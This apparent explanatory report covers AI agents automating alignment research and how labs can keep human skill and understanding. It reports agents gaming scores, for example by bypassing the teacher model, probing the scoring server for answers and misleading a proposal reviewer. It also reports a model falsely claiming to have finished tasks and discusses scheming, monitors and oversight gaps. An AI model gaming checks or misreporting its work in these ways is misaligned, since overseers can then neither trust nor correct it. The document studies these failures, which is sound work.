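# Preserving human expertise while AI automates alignment research

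## How AI came to do alignment research, and what people still do in it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and checking whether they do. Researchers train models to resist manipulation or admit uncertainty, build tests for deception, study how models work internally, and gather the evidence a company uses to decide whether to release a system. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks on their own, began to propose ideas, run experiments and write up results with little human help. This is called automated alignment research, and much of it happens at the frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models.

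### The plan to automate

In August 2022, before AI agents could do alignment research, OpenAI published an approach to alignment that ended with AI systems doing that research themselves. OpenAI reasoned that people would find it much easier to evaluate such research than to produce it. In July 2023 it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years, using a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote the paper on the first of the two experiments described below.

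OpenAI still aims to automate research. In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also work on alignment.

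*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the general form of the plan. People and many copies of one model, Agent N, research how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work with each new agent. The hope is that if each increase in capability is small, the current agent can always do the research needed to align the next one.

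### Two experiments

The experiment of April 2026 took up a problem that OpenAI's alignment researchers had posed in 2023: how to train a strong model well when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The weak supervisor stands in for people, the strong model for AI systems that surpass them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and had them judge which of two chat replies was better. They scored each training method by the "performance gap recovered":

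$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

A method scores 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Then they started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, each in an isolated workspace. The agents had a shared forum, shared storage for code and a remote server that scored any predictions they sent. Each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction and no prescribed workflow. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

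That result is striking, but the problem was narrow and the methods worked unevenly on new subjects. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because their way of reading the model's preferences was crude, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they work with.

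The agents also gamed the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by flipping a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. People had to notice and disqualify the entries, which they could do because they could still follow the methods. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them, but they do not expect the methods to stay this easy to follow if training rewards results alone.

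A second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave agents ten familiar failures to work on instead of one abstract problem. The agents tried to reduce deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief), susceptibility to jailbreaks and seven other failures in small open models. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark got zero overall. It also disqualified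 methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people submitted their ideas untested and could not revise them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Stronger researchers at frontier labs might also have done better. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

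The more telling test of where human effort belongs was whether agents did better when they started from a researcher's idea. Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with such an idea and 30 times without, and the two groups performed about equally well. Wen and colleagues had found that different starting directions helped a great deal, but those were vague hints meant to get the agents to explore different approaches. When they supplied specific ideas, written by Claude, performance fell. The two studies are therefore reasonably consistent in finding that current agents gain little from being told which method to try. They do not show that human ideas are worthless, since every run in the August study began with the agents reading literature that people had written.

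In both experiments people chose the problem, decided what would count as success and built the tests. Chen and colleagues also needed monitors to catch cheating, which turned up in 39 of 1,601 runs. In most of the 39, the AI resubmitted the same method for another chance at a high score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals.

### How much of the research AI now does

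Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures for AI research and development in general but not for alignment research by itself, and the two companies count different things.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how people and AI divide the company's AI research and development, based on Slack messages and other internal documents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work by August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, no AI involvement, to 5, no human involvement, and it means that an agent completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, where AI at least collaborates, and none had reached level 5. The index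 does not measure whether the work was correct. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such counts and that using AI to rate AI's work is a risk.

Anthropic's figures for a sample week in July show that safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. Computing power is a rough measure, but if these shares are typical, safety research at Anthropic is more automated than the rest.

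OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all research. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes, OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what people delegate. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

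Both companies say people still set the direction, and some evidence supports this. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two latest major models, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with the company's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weak points. The outside evaluator METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October, found that staff used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Readers cannot fully check that finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR used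 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

People may not keep their advantage in judgement. gentic.news reports an Anthropic comparison in which the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. People have also become the slow part of the process. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites an internal study showing that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This delay makes it tempting to review less.

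### How convincing research can be wrong

OpenAI's original plan assumed that checking alignment research is easier than doing it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is false for the most important parts, and that automating the research could produce a persuasive assessment that a dangerous system is safe. They assume that no AI is sabotaging the work.

Their argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if experts agree on whether the result is correct, as they do with a proof. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for success, though many are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

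An overall safety assessment depends on at least two of these. Researchers cannot test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must then judge how much the results reveal about what the powerful model would do. They must also judge how strong many pieces of imperfect evidence are when taken together. If the people who grade an agent's work consistently misjudge such questions, training on their grades will teach the agent the same errors.

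People make these mistakes without any AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the agents' mistakes would be harder to find:

- Training rewards research that human judges approve of. Suppose an agent is prone to a hundred kinds of error and reviewers recognise ninety. Training tends to remove the ninety, and the ten that remain are the ones reviewers miss. The work looks cleaner while its remaining faults have become invisible.
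- Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model under examination that it is being tested, which a human researcher would hardly do. Reviewers look for the slips they know from their colleagues.
- The agents' errors are correlated. Copies of a model share weights, training data and training process, so a blind spot in one is likely to be a blind spot in all. Ten human teams would share some assumptions too, but probably fewer.
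- Agents produce a great deal of research. Reviewers must hurry, and the hidden connections between results multiply.

Further ahead, an agent's case for safety may rest on concepts that people cannot follow at all.

Correlated errors can spoil an assessment even when every paper in it is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of clearing a model that is in fact scheming. If the papers were independent, the chance of all ten clearing it would be about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten papers would then wrongly clear a scheming model, the model's chance of passing is at least 5%.

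In most sciences, later work would expose the error. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium once thought to carry light, after experiments cast doubt on it and a better theory replaced it. Alignment research lacks a safe way to discover such an error, because testing an overoptimistic assessment means releasing a misaligned system.

The claim that errors in AI research will be harder to spot than human ones is a prediction supported by mechanisms, and Bowkis and colleagues don't test it by comparing the two directly. The failures they cite from current models are mostly ones that people catch, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Chen and colleagues, who discuss the argument, chose their ten failures partly to avoid this problem, since fixed benchmarks decided whether a fix worked. But somebody still had to make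 the fuzzy judgement that the benchmarks captured deception or sycophancy. The scoring tricks that surprised Wen and colleagues occurred even though the problem was chosen for its clear measure of success. The mechanisms look sound, but their strength is unknown.

### What people are still needed for

On this evidence, AI can devise most training methods for a well-measured fault without human help. People still have to decide which faults matter and what would count as fixing them. They also have to notice when a score is good for the wrong reasons, judge what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one, weigh evidence whose parts may all fail together, and take responsibility for the decision to release a model.

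Bowkis and colleagues expect that choosing better judges and improving review procedures would not be enough, because human judgement itself is limited. They put more hope in "scalable oversight", methods that break a hard question into parts that people can assess more easily. But some of those parts still require human judgement, and the tests they propose for these methods treat expert verdicts as the correct answers. Expertise also needs upkeep, because people who rely on automation can lose the ability to work without it.

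Four measures are meant to keep people able to do alignment research, though one objection is that research at a human pace may be too slow to matter. A comprehension gate bars a technique from use until named people have shown that they understand it. Pacing deliberately limits the speed of AI research so that researchers have time to understand new results well enough to use, criticise and extend them. In human-only replication, people working without AI help repeat or re-derive a result that AI produced. A research reserve is a group of people that a lab or other institution maintains so that they can do alignment research without current AI systems.

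## Finding out whether researchers are losing skill or understanding

As AI takes over research, people can lose three things. The first is general research skill, such as being able to design an experiment or find a bug without help. The second is understanding of their own project, such as what the code does, why the team ran its experiments, and what went wrong. The third is judgement about which problems are worth working on and which results to believe.

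Skill, understanding and judgement can decline separately, so each needs its own test. An excellent experimenter may know little about a project that agents built last week, and someone who has studied that project closely may be unable to start another one alone. Either may be poor at telling a promising idea from a dull one. An unaided task on unfamiliar material tests skill, and questions about a person's recent work test understanding. Testing judgement requires people to commit to a choice between pieces of work before they know which one others will rate higher, or which will turn out better.

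A poor result also does not always mean that a researcher has lost skill. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in supervising AI. A reviewer who misses an error in ten minutes but would find it in an hour needs more time. One who would miss it however long they looked needs practice or never had the skill. Only an earlier measurement of the same person can show a decline.

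### Why supervisors lose practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Engineers automate what they can, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades because the person no longer does the work. It also requires knowing what the system is currently doing, which is hard to keep track of by watching. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) put it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more the system can do, the less prepared its operator is when needed.

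Bainbridge's argument therefore predicts a loss of both skill and understanding. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop reading what they approve.

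Plant operators sit idle until an alarm sounds, but alignment researchers direct agents all day, which is a kind of practice. That practice helps them catch an agent's mistakes only if it exercises the skills needed to do so.

### Programmers learning with and without AI

The best experimental evidence on learning comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. Each person had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a random half had an AI assistant that could produce the full answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

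The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), a news report for *Nature*. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although all of its members completed both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

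Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything; they were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose how to work, the more curious or able people may simply have asked better questions.

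For alignment researchers, this bears mainly on how well they understand new work, because nobody in the trial had any knowledge of Trio to lose. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same distinction between using expertise and forming it, and points out that a professional who meets an unfamiliar library is forming expertise again. An alignment researcher is in that position whenever an agent invents a method. The effect may be a different size for researchers, though. The participants received a flat fee to work as fast as they could for an hour, whereas researchers work on a project for weeks and have reasons to learn it. But the trial used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because people spend less time thinking about what to ask.

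### Doctors before and after AI

The most cited evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. The centres introduced an AI tool that flags possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it on some days but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

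Six points in three months is a large drop for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. But the study did not randomise doctors to AI exposure. The patients seen before and after the exposure differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The analysis adjusted for such differences, but Zhou expects that some confounding remains. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

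A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 29.7% before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69.

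The two studies can both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it might be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) classes the Polish finding as a signal from a single study open to confounding, which seems fair.

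The Polish arrangement is the closer match for a lab, because the lab's researchers will keep using AI while they supervise it. The task is much less similar. Colonoscopy offers hundreds of comparable cases and a clear count of what doctors found, while alignment research has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate. A 2018 study that Lenharo describes may be a closer parallel to years of delegation. The accountants in it had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI, and by the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

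There is good evidence that people learn less about new material when AI does the work, and weaker, conflicting evidence that experts lose what they already know. None of this evidence comes from alignment researchers, so a lab has to measure its own researchers' skill and understanding. It can't rely on usage logs for this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that such logs cover mostly skilled workers but do not record who is learning what, while the controlled studies cover mostly students and novices over short periods.

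### Code review in 224 organisations

Review records are the easiest place to look for signs that researchers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code, from early 2024, before coding agents left traces in these records, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. The true share could be higher, because many tools leave no traces. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

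Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of core contributors and found that, in June 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed 78% of merged AI pull requests and 78% of the others. Counting every pull request equally gives 71% for AI pull requests and 79% for the others, which looks like neglect of AI code, but repositories that merge a great many pull requests dominate those figures.

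Suppose one repository has 20 core contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI pull requests, while another has two contributors and reviews 40 of its 100. Pooling the requests gives a review rate of 60%, but weighting by contributors gives 76%, because most contributors work in the repository that reviews more. Both figures are correct, but the pooled rate describes the typical AI pull request, while the weighted rate describes the repository where the typical contributor works. The difference suggests that AI code is reviewed least often where few people merge a lot of it, which is the situation a lab with many agents should worry about.

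Human comments followed a different trend from review rates. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for code without detected AI use and to 36% for AI code. Part of this decline occurred simply because pull requests now contain more lines. Monthly figures published by Bodkin and colleagues imply about 1.45 comments per reviewed pull request in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, for both AI and other code. Reviewers wrote roughly a quarter fewer comments on each request, even though the average request contained far more code.

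Human review declined most among "fleet operators", which Bodkin and colleagues define as accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. The share of code from these 42 accounts that humans reviewed fell from around half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, or to 44% counting only repositories active throughout. Because the definition is based only on volume, some of these accounts may use ordinary scripts and no AI.

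All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, whose habits may differ from those inside a frontier lab. It also measures reviewers' attention rather than their understanding, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, or comment on the spelling and miss the bug.

### What lab staff report

Some lab employees describe a loss of understanding that the review records cannot show. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2026 statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models. Selsam added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, said that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read what the first has produced, and that people were still reading the code about one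 model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

These statements are mostly about understanding. Someone who has stopped reading code may still be able to read it, and only Selsam mentions lost ability. Three people who chose to speak are also not a representative sample of their companies, and other developers report the opposite. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 37% described taking on work that had been beyond them before AI, and some said they had learned new skills with it. Both kinds of testimony can help decide what to test, but neither shows what a person can do without AI.

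### Metrics for a lab, and a test of judgement

The fullest list of things a lab could track comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their central quantity is the gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

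Automation can change both how much checking is needed and how much people are able to do. Agents produce more work to check. They can also free people's time for checking, though Chan and colleagues note that a company may use that time to make its models more capable. And if researchers stop working with the code, they can lose the hands-on knowledge they need to find errors.

Chan and colleagues consider three oversight metrics the most feasible to start with: how often AI makes or shapes high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. Counting incidents in which an AI subverted the research takes more effort. The most demanding is a retrospective on defects, in which a company examines the errors it eventually found to determine how long each went unnoticed and who or what had reviewed it.

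The retrospective comes closest to measuring whether people catch mistakes, but it covers only errors that somebody finds, and its results come late. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics tests what staff understand, and that no value of them shows when automation has gone too far. This is fair, although Chan and colleagues never offer the metrics as a rule for when to stop automating. They intend companies to read the metrics together. For instance, a rise in both AI decisions and defects would be a warning.

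Judgement is harder to measure. The nearest thing to a test is *TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026 to see whether AI models can tell good safety research from bad. A model makes 92 choices, each between two research proposals, and its score is the share that match expert labels. The best model scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near chance and one scored below it.

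These results suggest that people's judgement is still worth protecting, because current models could not replace it. They are in some tension with the Anthropic comparison, in which a model's choice of next step was usually better than the human's. But choosing the next step within a session is a smaller decision than choosing which project to pursue, and models may well be good at choosing steps but bad at choosing projects.

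A lab could give its researchers a test of this kind every year. The test would need many pairs. With 92 pairs, the score of someone who agrees with the experts 77% of the time has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the test would detect only a large decline in one person. The lab should also fix the labels in advance. If the experts who write them rely on the same AI as the people taking the test, both groups' judgments may shift in the same way, leaving the score unchanged.

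### Why activity can look healthy while understanding falls

Counts of reviews and approvals show that reviews happened, but people can put less and less thought into each one without changing the counts. For example, a hypothetical team might review 80 of its 100 monthly changes in 40 hours, or 30 minutes per change. If agents then raised the number of changes to 280 a month and the team still reviewed 80% of them in 40 hours, the review rate would be the same, but each reviewed change would get less than 11 minutes.

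Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of what reviews and automatic checks can miss. A team of five runs a system that tries many ways of training a model, scores each attempt and passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code. Somebody reviewed every pull request, reviews took the usual time and all the automatic checks passed. When an examiner asks what happens to an attempt that stops early, the team's lead says the system excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed attempts. An attempt that stopped early could therefore have outscored completed ones, and nobody on the team knows whether one ever did.

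The lead had explained the overall design well, and only a follow-up question about a specific failure exposed the gap. Bodkin and colleagues use the case to argue that healthy process metrics cannot prove that a team understands its work. But the team's volume of code had tripled while comments per line fell, and this warning sign was why the examiners picked it. Measures of attention relative to output are therefore more informative than review rates. A lab can use them to decide where to look, but it still has to question people to find out what they know.

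### Choosing skills and testing them

A lab cannot protect every skill, and should start with those whose loss would let errors go unnoticed. For each skill, it can ask what would catch a mistake if nobody had that skill any more. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions this way. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts, which people need to supervise AI, and left out code writing because a web search or an AI query easily corrects syntax errors. The table applies the same question to some tasks in alignment research.

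| Skill | What would catch an error if people lost it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a library's syntax | The program usually fails to run | Let it go |
| Starting and watching routine training runs | Alarms and visibly failed runs catch most faults | Let most people drop it |
| Reading the code that scores an experiment | Often nothing, since a wrong score looks like any other | Protect |
| Seeing that a method earned its score by a trick | Automatic monitors, which catch some tricks | Protect |
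| Judging whether a result on a small model holds for a large one | Perhaps nothing until the large model is in use | Protect |

The testing itself could go as follows.

1. List what researchers on a team do in a typical month, including the tasks they have recently handed to agents. Ask of each task what would catch an error, how much harm the error could do, and how long a person would need to relearn the skill.
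2. Turn each protected skill into a task with a known answer. For reading and criticising experiments, write short reports with the code attached and plant one serious flaw in most of them. Leave some sound, because otherwise a person could score perfectly by objecting to everything.
3. Take the baseline now, without AI and under observation. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Screen recordings solved the problem.
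4. Give part of the test at normal working speed and part with ample time. If people fail only at speed, they are short of attention and still have the skill.
5. Repeat the test every six months with new material of the same difficulty. Write two versions in advance and let half the group take each one first, so that a harder version does not look like a decline.
6. Decide beforehand how large a fall will trigger action, and keep individual scores out of performance reviews. People who fear for their jobs will prepare for the test, and the lab will learn only how well they prepare.

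Suppose 20 researchers each examine ten flawed reports and five sound ones. At the baseline they find 140 of the 200 flaws, or 70%. Six months later they find 116, or 58%. The margin of error puts the 12-point fall roughly between 3 and 21 points, so the lab has reason to think it is real. With only five researchers and the same percentages, the range would run from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 31, and the lab could conclude almost nothing. Both ranges are somewhat too narrow or too wide because each person's answers tend to be alike, so the lab should calculate each researcher's own change and look at the spread. At 12 minutes a report, each sitting takes three hours per person, so two sittings a year take the whole group 120 hours.

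A fall in measured skill or understanding would not prove that AI caused it, because other things also change between the first measurement and the second, as they did in the Polish study. A lab could get better evidence by randomly assigning half the group to work one day a week without agents, then comparing how the two halves change.

It also helps to test people on the same kind of task with AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnosis in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. Testing only the doctors or only the model would not have shown that the doctors gained little from a model that outscored them. In alignment research, the same three scores would show whether a human reviewer adds anything to the AI's own check.

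This procedure tests skill. To find out whether people understand a project they ran, someone needs to question them about it before they have time to look up the answers. Independent comprehension audits are one way to organise this. A team can also test itself with less effort. Before opening the results, each member writes down what they expect the code to do in some unusual case, such as a run that stops early, and the team then tries it.

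### Letting some skills go

Keeping a skill takes time that a small alignment team could use for other work. An afternoon spent practising syntax, for example, could go to checking whether a safety test measures the right thing. People have also given up skills before without much harm. Few programmers now write assembly, the low-level instructions of a particular chip. Chan and colleagues use this as an analogy for AI, noting that higher-level languages let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. The information scientist Kevin Crowston, whom Lenharo interviewed, hopes that awareness of skill loss will lead people to consider which skills they want to maintain and which they are willing to outsource.

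The analogy with assembly is weaker than it looks. Compilers, the programs that translate a higher-level language for the chip, rarely make mistakes, and their output is predictable when the programmer's instructions are clear. Agents misread instructions, and some of them game the scoring. People who delegate to agents therefore can't yet forget about the underlying work the way programmers who use compilers can mostly forget about assembly.

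Skills also depend on each other, so a lab that drops one may lose another. A lab might stop having researchers write code because agents now do it well, but it would still want them to be able to debug. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who could debug were those who had written their own code and fixed their own errors. Perhaps people can learn to debug another way, such as by practising on flawed code that agents wrote, but nobody has shown this for alignment research. Until someone does, a lab that stops practising a skill should continue testing any skills it wants to preserve that may depend on it, and be ready to bring the practice back.

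## Deciding what people must understand before an AI-invented technique is used

If a lab requires only that somebody "understand" a technique before anyone uses it, a researcher who has read an agent's summary can honestly claim to meet the requirement. The lab has to specify what people must be able to do, and how much of that they must be able to do before anyone uses the technique in an experiment, a large training run or a product.

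Different people need different standards of understanding. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that whether understanding is adequate depends on who has it, what it is about and what it is for. A materials scientist and a community representative can know different things about a new technology and still each understand it well enough for their own responsibilities. In a lab, the engineer who runs a training method needs to know its settings, while the person who approves a model's release needs to know what problems the method might hide.

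### Four levels of understanding

A person may be able to repeat a technique, predict what it will do on new cases, say when it will fail, or explain why it works. Each ability helps them catch a different kind of error.

Someone who can repeat the recipe can describe every step from the code and carry it out without an agent's help. Requiring this exposes differences between what a technique does and what its write-up claims. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent bypassed the teacher model whose supervision the experiment was meant to study. Anyone writing out that method step by step would have noticed that it never used the teacher. But people can carry out every step correctly and still be wrong about which part of the technique makes it work.

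Asking people to predict results exposes mistaken ideas about what the technique depends on. Before the run, the person writes down what they expect to happen with a new subject, a larger model or half the data. In the same experiment, the best method did far better on mathematics than on coding, so a researcher who had expected the two scores to match would have learned that they did not know what the method needed from its data. The new cases should be ones where guessing "about the same as before" does badly, because otherwise a correct prediction is weak evidence that the person understands the technique.

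Knowing when a technique fails means being able to name the conditions under which it stops working or does harm, and a sign that would reveal the failure. People who know this can recognize plans to use the technique outside its limits. Suppose a method treats the majority vote of several models as the right answer. A researcher who knows that it fails when the models share a misconception will not use it on subjects the models all learned from the same faulty sources.

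An explanation of why a technique works can reveal that it scored well for the wrong reason. But Zhu and colleagues point out that an explanation can satisfy its audience and still be false. An explanation is therefore useful only if it implies some result that rival explanations do not, and someone has checked that result. For example, a training method might lower the rate of deceptive answers because the model has become more honest or because it has learned to recognise the test. Researchers could repeat the method, predict its scores on similar tests and list its known failures without finding out which explanation is true.

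A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Engineers often know from experience when a method breaks without knowing why. In the fictional case that Bodkin and colleagues describe, the team's lead explained the system's design well but was wrong about what the code did with attempts that stopped early. A lab should therefore test each ability directly, though not necessarily in the same person. Bodkin and colleagues would accept a team's understanding if each important aspect of the work has at least one contributor who can answer for it.

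### A minimum below which oversight is empty

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least that a person in a given role must understand to oversee work that AI does. They argue that a person below this threshold still approves or rejects the work, but lacks the knowledge to do so for good reasons.

Someone above the threshold has three capacities. Verification is the ability to find unsupported steps and contradictions in an answer that reads well. Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result, including its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an AI summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or call in someone else. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another.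 A reviewer who finds every inconsistency in a report but never asks whether the experiment should have gone ahead is still below the threshold.

The understanding required is well short of full mastery. A programmer need not remember syntax, but must be able to reason about what should always hold in a program and how it can break.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly rather than gradually. While everything runs normally, the AI makes up for what its supervisors no longer know, so the work looks as competent as ever. When something unusual happens, people have to work out which assumption failed. They think better AI does not remove this danger, because rarer failures give people less practice.

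This argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues report no experiment in which oversight held up until understanding fell to a certain level and then failed. Oversight may well decline gradually, with a few more errors getting through for each piece of knowledge people forget. A minimum level of understanding would still be useful in that case, like the pass mark in a driving test, but somebody would have to choose it by weighing harm against cost rather than expect to discover it.

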